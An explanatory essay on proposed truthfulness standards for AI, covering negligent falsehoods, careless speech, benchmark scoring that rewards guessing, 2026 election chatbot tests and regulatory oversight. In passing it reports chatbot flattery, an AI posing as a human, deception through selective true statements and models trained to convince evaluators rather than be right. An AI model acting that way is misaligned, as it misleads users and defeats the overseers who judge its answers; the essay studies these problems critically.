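Evans and colleagues call an AI honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if what it states is true. A chatbot that has learned the wrong closing time for a library and repeats it is honest but not truthful.

"Truthful AI" (2021) favours truthfulness over honesty as the standard because outsiders can check a statement against the world without knowing what the AI believes, or whether it believes anything. A rule about honesty would also be easy to evade. A company could train its sales chatbot to believe that its hats block all ultraviolet light, and the chatbot would then mislead customers without being dishonest. Researchers have since found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside some models, so testing for honesty looks more feasible than it did in 2021, but a chatbot trained to hold false beliefs would still pass such a test.

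The standard is deliberately narrow. An AI may always stay silent, and it may mislead people with true statements. Evans and colleagues would prefer that it not mislead people at all, but they thought a broader rule would be too vague to enforce. They hoped users could expose some misleading answers with follow-up questions, such as whether a day's independent research would change the user's mind. An AI that had picked its facts to mislead would then have to admit it, refuse to answer, or break the rule by stating a falsehood.

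### When is a falsehood negligent?

No system can avoid every error, so the proposed rule forbids only negligent falsehoods. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Evaluators would judge a statement by what AI systems in general could have known at the time. If they considered only the system that made the statement, a company could escape blame by using a weak one.

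In one version, evaluators with all the evidence score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and a panel of benchmark AI systems scores it too. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a travel chatbot says that a museum is open today. If the museum never opens on Mondays and today is Monday, the evaluators might give the statement 0.05 and the benchmark systems 0.1, which makes it negligent. If the museum closed an hour ago because of a burst pipe, the benchmark systems might give the statement 0.9, so it isn't negligent. The standard becomes stricter as better systems join the panel.

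Unlike negligence in defamation law, this test doesn't depend on how careful the company was. Its weakness is that models' errors are correlated, so the benchmark systems may share the chatbot's mistake and make a widespread error look unavoidable. Evans and colleagues expected this problem in industries where every system has the same incentives, and suggested that evaluators build their own AI for comparison. That AI wouldn't share those incentives, but it might still make the same mistakes if it were trained on the same web pages.

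On questions with no settled answer, such as how minimum wages affect employment, evaluators would penalise only overconfidence. An AI could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

### Judging statements and certifying systems

Adjudicators, one of two kinds of body that Evans and colleagues say could apply the rule, would judge particular statements after someone complained. Cheap software would handle most complaints by predicting what a full investigation would find, which would leave enough money for expert panels in the hard cases. The penalty would fall on the developer or the operator, depending on whose choices caused the falsehood. Neither would be at fault if the falsehood came from a source that the AI had reasonably relied on.

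Certifiers would test whole systems before release. One measure they could use is the average severity of a system's false claims, where the severity of each claim is

(1 − accuracy)ᵃ

If a is 1, two half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one complete falsehood; if a is 3, it takes eight. A certifier using a high value of a is therefore less likely to treat many small inaccuracies as worse than a serious lie.

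Certifiers could also search for the questions that produce a system's worst answers. Almost any model will say something absurd if the prompt is strange enough, so for these cases Evans and colleagues suggest the more modest requirement that the model never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. The certificate is useful only if the company releases the system the certifier tested, and companies update chatbots often.

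### Why AI could face stricter rules

People would find this standard unbearable because they would have to give up white lies and avoid saying anything that experts consider probably false, and enforcing it would take constant surveillance. Evans and colleagues think applying it to AI would be much less burdensome. Operators can record everything a system says, and software can check much of it. Checking whether a statement is true is usually easier than tracing the harm it did. Developers might also be able to build systems that can't lie even when an operator tells them to. If the rules were bad, people would still be free to say what the AI could not.

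Privacy concerns weaken the argument about records, because a log of what a chatbot said also includes what users told it about their health or marriages. Software can do routine checks without anyone reading the conversation, but a disputed case will probably need a human reader. The expectation that AI could meet a higher standard has held up better. On Artificial Analysis' factual questions, the best models now rarely give a wrong answer when they can't give a right one.

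Evans and colleagues doubted that customer demand alone would produce such a standard, because customers miss many falsehoods and have little reason to pay for benefits to other people. They compared lying to corruption, which markets have not eliminated even though most customers dislike it.

### Careless speech

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell worry more about "careless speech" than about outright falsehoods. Careless speech means plausible, confident answers that contain small errors, misleading references, oversimplifications or a bias toward one school of thought. The idea draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. One careless answer does little damage, but millions could gradually make what people know poorer and more uniform.

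Wachter and colleagues searched European law for duties to tell the truth and found few, most of which apply only to particular sectors, professions or public bodies. The most promising precedent was a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Wachter and colleagues propose a new legal duty on companies that provide language models to minimise careless speech. These companies would have to draw on a wider and more representative range of sources, and the public would have a say in how the companies align models with the truth.

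The two proposals differ most over what an answer leaves out. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a voter when her postal ballot is due, but doesn't mention that a witness has to sign it. The chatbot hasn't broken the rule against negligent falsehoods, because everything it said was true. The duty to avoid careless speech could cover the omission, which may lead her to cast an invalid ballot.

But a general duty of completeness would be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to decide how much an answer about the French Revolution may simplify and which historians it must mention. The narrower rule is a better starting point because a company can more easily tell whether it has complied. Regulators could then require completeness on subjects like voting and medicine, where someone can list in advance what a person needs to know.

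### Giving credit for "I don't know"

A model can avoid most negligent falsehoods by admitting when it doesn't know something, but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues explain the problem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions with four options each, and it knows 60 of the answers and has no idea about the rest. It scores 60 if it leaves the other 40 blank, but about 70 if it guesses, because about ten of the guesses will be right. Developers want high scores on such tests, so they have a reason to train their models to guess.

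The remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, tell the model what it is, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and a blank earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right can expect to gain

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. The guesser in the example loses 90 points for its 30 wrong answers and ends with −20, while the model that left the questions blank still has 60. A tester could set t at 0.5 for film trivia, where a mistake would lose one point, and at 0.99 for drug doses, where it would lose 99.

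Kalai and colleagues wanted the main benchmarks to change their scoring because they thought a few hallucination tests would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. So far the clearest changes have come from new tests. AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.5, and ConfidenceBench scores the probability a model gives for its answer. Humanity's First Exam, also new in 2026, still reports the share of questions each model gets right, which guessing can only raise. But models improved a great deal on AA-Omniscience within a year, so a prominent new test may do more good than Kalai and colleagues expected.

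### What testers can do to a model

Asking a model the same question many times can reveal falsehoods that it states only rarely. If a false claim turns up in a share p of a model's answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of answers to a question contain a false claim, a tester who asks the question 150 times has a 95% chance of finding the claim. Testers can therefore find rare falsehoods about one person or county by asking repeatedly, but only if they think to ask about that person or county.

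A developer can run such tests before release, search its logs afterwards, and update every copy of the model at once. Each of these methods has failed at least once. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in the ChatGPT update that the company later withdrew. Anthropic was slow to notice the Philadelphia tip in its own logs. An update also spreads a new mistake as fast as a correction, so someone has to test again after every change.

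### Voters' questions in 2026

Evans and colleagues also suggested that independent organisations try to catch released systems in falsehoods and publish the results, as consumer watchdogs do with other products. The American midterm elections of November 2026 showed how this works. Voting rules suit such tests because officials publish the right answers, though these vary by state and keep changing.

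*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a June 2026 test of six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit. The researchers chose ten states where election rules had changed or were in dispute. For each state, they wrote 15 ordinary questions a voter might ask and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They asked each model every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. For the ordinary questions, they also wrote reference answers listing everything a voter would need to know.

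In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 12% were wrong or out of date, including two in which Meta's Muse Spark gave a date for Election Day that was one day late. Another 16% got the main point right but left out something, such as a deadline, without which a person could lose her vote. A rule against negligent falsehoods would cover at most the 12%, while a duty to avoid careless speech could also cover the 16%.

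OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. The differences among those four mean little, because de la Fuente and colleagues asked each model only 150 ordinary questions in English, once each. Across all six models, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55% in Spanish. The models were much better at resisting false claims, and none endorsed more than 4% of those in the English questions.

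Other tests that year produced very different error rates. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) examined ChatGPT and Google AI. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described a test of four chatbots by the company Forum AI. In November, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported on a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

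| Test | Date | What counted as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | 2026 | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues (English) | June 2026 | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Wrong or outdated on voting logistics | 14% |
| Forum AI | May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |

These tests covered different chatbots and used different questions, so their results don't contradict one another. But a company can cite whichever result suits it, and a voter has no way to decide among them. A certifier would have to choose one set of questions and one definition of an error, then keep enough of the questions secret that developers couldn't train models on the answers.

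### How the companies responded

In the test that NPR reported, about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, through which other companies build Claude into their products. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

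Companies made the same objection in 2024. CBS News reported that Meta complained that testers had used a model meant for developers, and said that most answers from its consumer product sent people to official sources. According to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, Anthropic planned to put its election safeguards in the Claude chatbot first and hoped to improve the developer version later. Two years later, the company still gave the developer interface as a possible reason for wrong answers.

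The objection is partly fair, since De la Fuente and colleagues also used developer interfaces for five of their six models and acknowledge that voters might see different answers. But voters also use apps that other companies have built through those interfaces, and a wrong deadline does the same damage there. A truthfulness standard should cover both the AI companies' own apps and their developer interfaces, and require separate results for each.

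Anthropic also responded to the Forum AI study by asking to see the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The request is reasonable because a developer can't fix or dispute an error without seeing the question and the answer.

### Did the fixes hold?

The best evidence that companies can fix such errors comes from States United, which tested Google AI and ChatGPT twice. In 2025, 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained factual errors. In 2026, neither made any in Arizona, Pennsylvania or Michigan, according to CyberScoop.

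States United also found that ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates 88.9% of the time when asked who was running in the primaries for governor. Around February 2, during the study, Google AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links, apparently more often for elections than for other subjects. Google makes no claims of its own in a list of links, so some of the improvement may have come from answering less. A list of links is better than a wrong answer, but voters still have to find the right answer themselves.

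OpenAI tried to improve the answers themselves. On October 20, two weeks before the election, it announced in an update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT was now using voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials and monitors changes. The new source served American users in every language at once, so it could have narrowed the gap between English and Spanish answers. NPR's figures for ChatGPT come from the same month, so they are weak evidence of whether the change worked. A proper test would put the same questions to ChatGPT many times before and after the change, and add new questions to check that OpenAI had fixed more than the reported errors.

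### What regulators and auditors cover

The European Commission has strong powers over AI developers but no general rule against false answers to enforce. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported. The AI Act requires these developers to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Commission's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among these risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model that systematically deceived voters might count as manipulative, but one that got a registration deadline wrong probably wouldn't. The Act does require accuracy from "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but ordinary chatbots aren't in that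 category.

Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that the U.S. companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These steps carry out voluntary commitments they made to the White House in September. None of them concerns whether a model's answers are true. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 and could still cover truthfulness, but the auditors are supposed to be in place a month before the standards they would audit against are due.

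An auditor also has a reason to be lenient with the company that pays it. Evans and colleagues mention an alternative in which the government sets the standard and authorises private regulators to enforce it. Those regulators would still compete for developers' business, so the government would have to check their work and withdraw its approval from lax ones.

Any standard will also miss some systems. Users can run open-weight models on their own computers, and an AI can avoid rules for AI by posing as a human, as Claude did in Philadelphia. Evans and colleagues suggest starting with places with a gatekeeper, such as app stores, which could admit only certified systems.

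### Credible or true?

A certifier can only measure whether its evaluators believe a statement, so developers may end up training models to convince evaluators. This also trains the models to be right on questions the evaluators can answer themselves, such as when a voting deadline falls, but not necessarily on questions the evaluators can't answer.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators need to understand a subject at least as well as the AI they judge. If they don't, they must either penalise claims they can't verify, and lose the benefit of what the AI knows, or accept those claims and leave the AI free to lie. In 2021, groups of human experts could still outperform AI on almost any question. That is no longer a safe assumption, and models already solve nearly all the logic problems that ordinary people find hardest. When an AI knows more than its evaluators, software can check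 some of its answers, such as formal proofs. For the rest, evaluators will need help from AI systems that may make the same errors the evaluators are looking for.

A ban on falsehoods could also encourage other kinds of deception. A sales chatbot that can't lie about a mattress can still quote only the good reviews, or tell a moving story about a customer with a bad back. If a certificate makes buyers trust the chatbot more, some could end up worse off than with a chatbot they knew was unreliable. Follow-up questions protect only the buyers who think to ask them. Certifiers should therefore state prominently that they tested for false statements but not for manipulation.

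### Who chooses the judges?

Evans and colleagues take seriously the fear of a "Ministry of Truth" like the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government could appoint adjudicators sympathetic to it, whose rulings would become precedents. Later adjudicators might rely on AI systems that the first group had certified, so the original bias would persist after everyone who introduced it had left.

A US executive order from July 2025 mixes truthfulness with politics. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. It also requires the models to avoid "ideological dogmas", and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Another administration could keep the truthfulness requirement and choose a different example of dogma. The order applies only to government purchases, but an adjudicator with power over every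 chatbot would also be tempted to add political requirements to a truthfulness standard.

Having several bodies makes it harder for one faction to control the result, but more likely that a faction will control at least one body. If there are five, each with an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance that at least one is captured is 41%, but the chance that a majority is captured is under 1%. Penalties should therefore require agreement among most of the bodies. The risk of a captured majority is higher if one government appoints or funds all five, because their chances of capture are then far from independent.

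Evans and colleagues also consider decentralised methods, such as those of Wikipedia and prediction markets, where people bet on what will turn out to be true. These methods are harder for an interest group to take over. But prediction markets work best on questions that events will soon settle, so they could help predict next month's unemployment figure but would be much less useful in a dispute about what caused a war.

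Honest adjudicators can be wrong for a long time. In March 2020, the World Health Organization stated as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. An adjudicator that spring would probably have accepted this and ruled against an AI that said otherwise. Evans and colleagues would let an AI contradict the official view if it made clear that it was doing so, and would have adjudicators revisit their rulings as evidence changed. But a developer that risks a fine for disagreeing with the official view, and nothing for repeating it, will probably train its models to repeat it. The best protection is to reserve heavy penalties for falsehoods that any informed person would recognise, such as the wrong date for an election.
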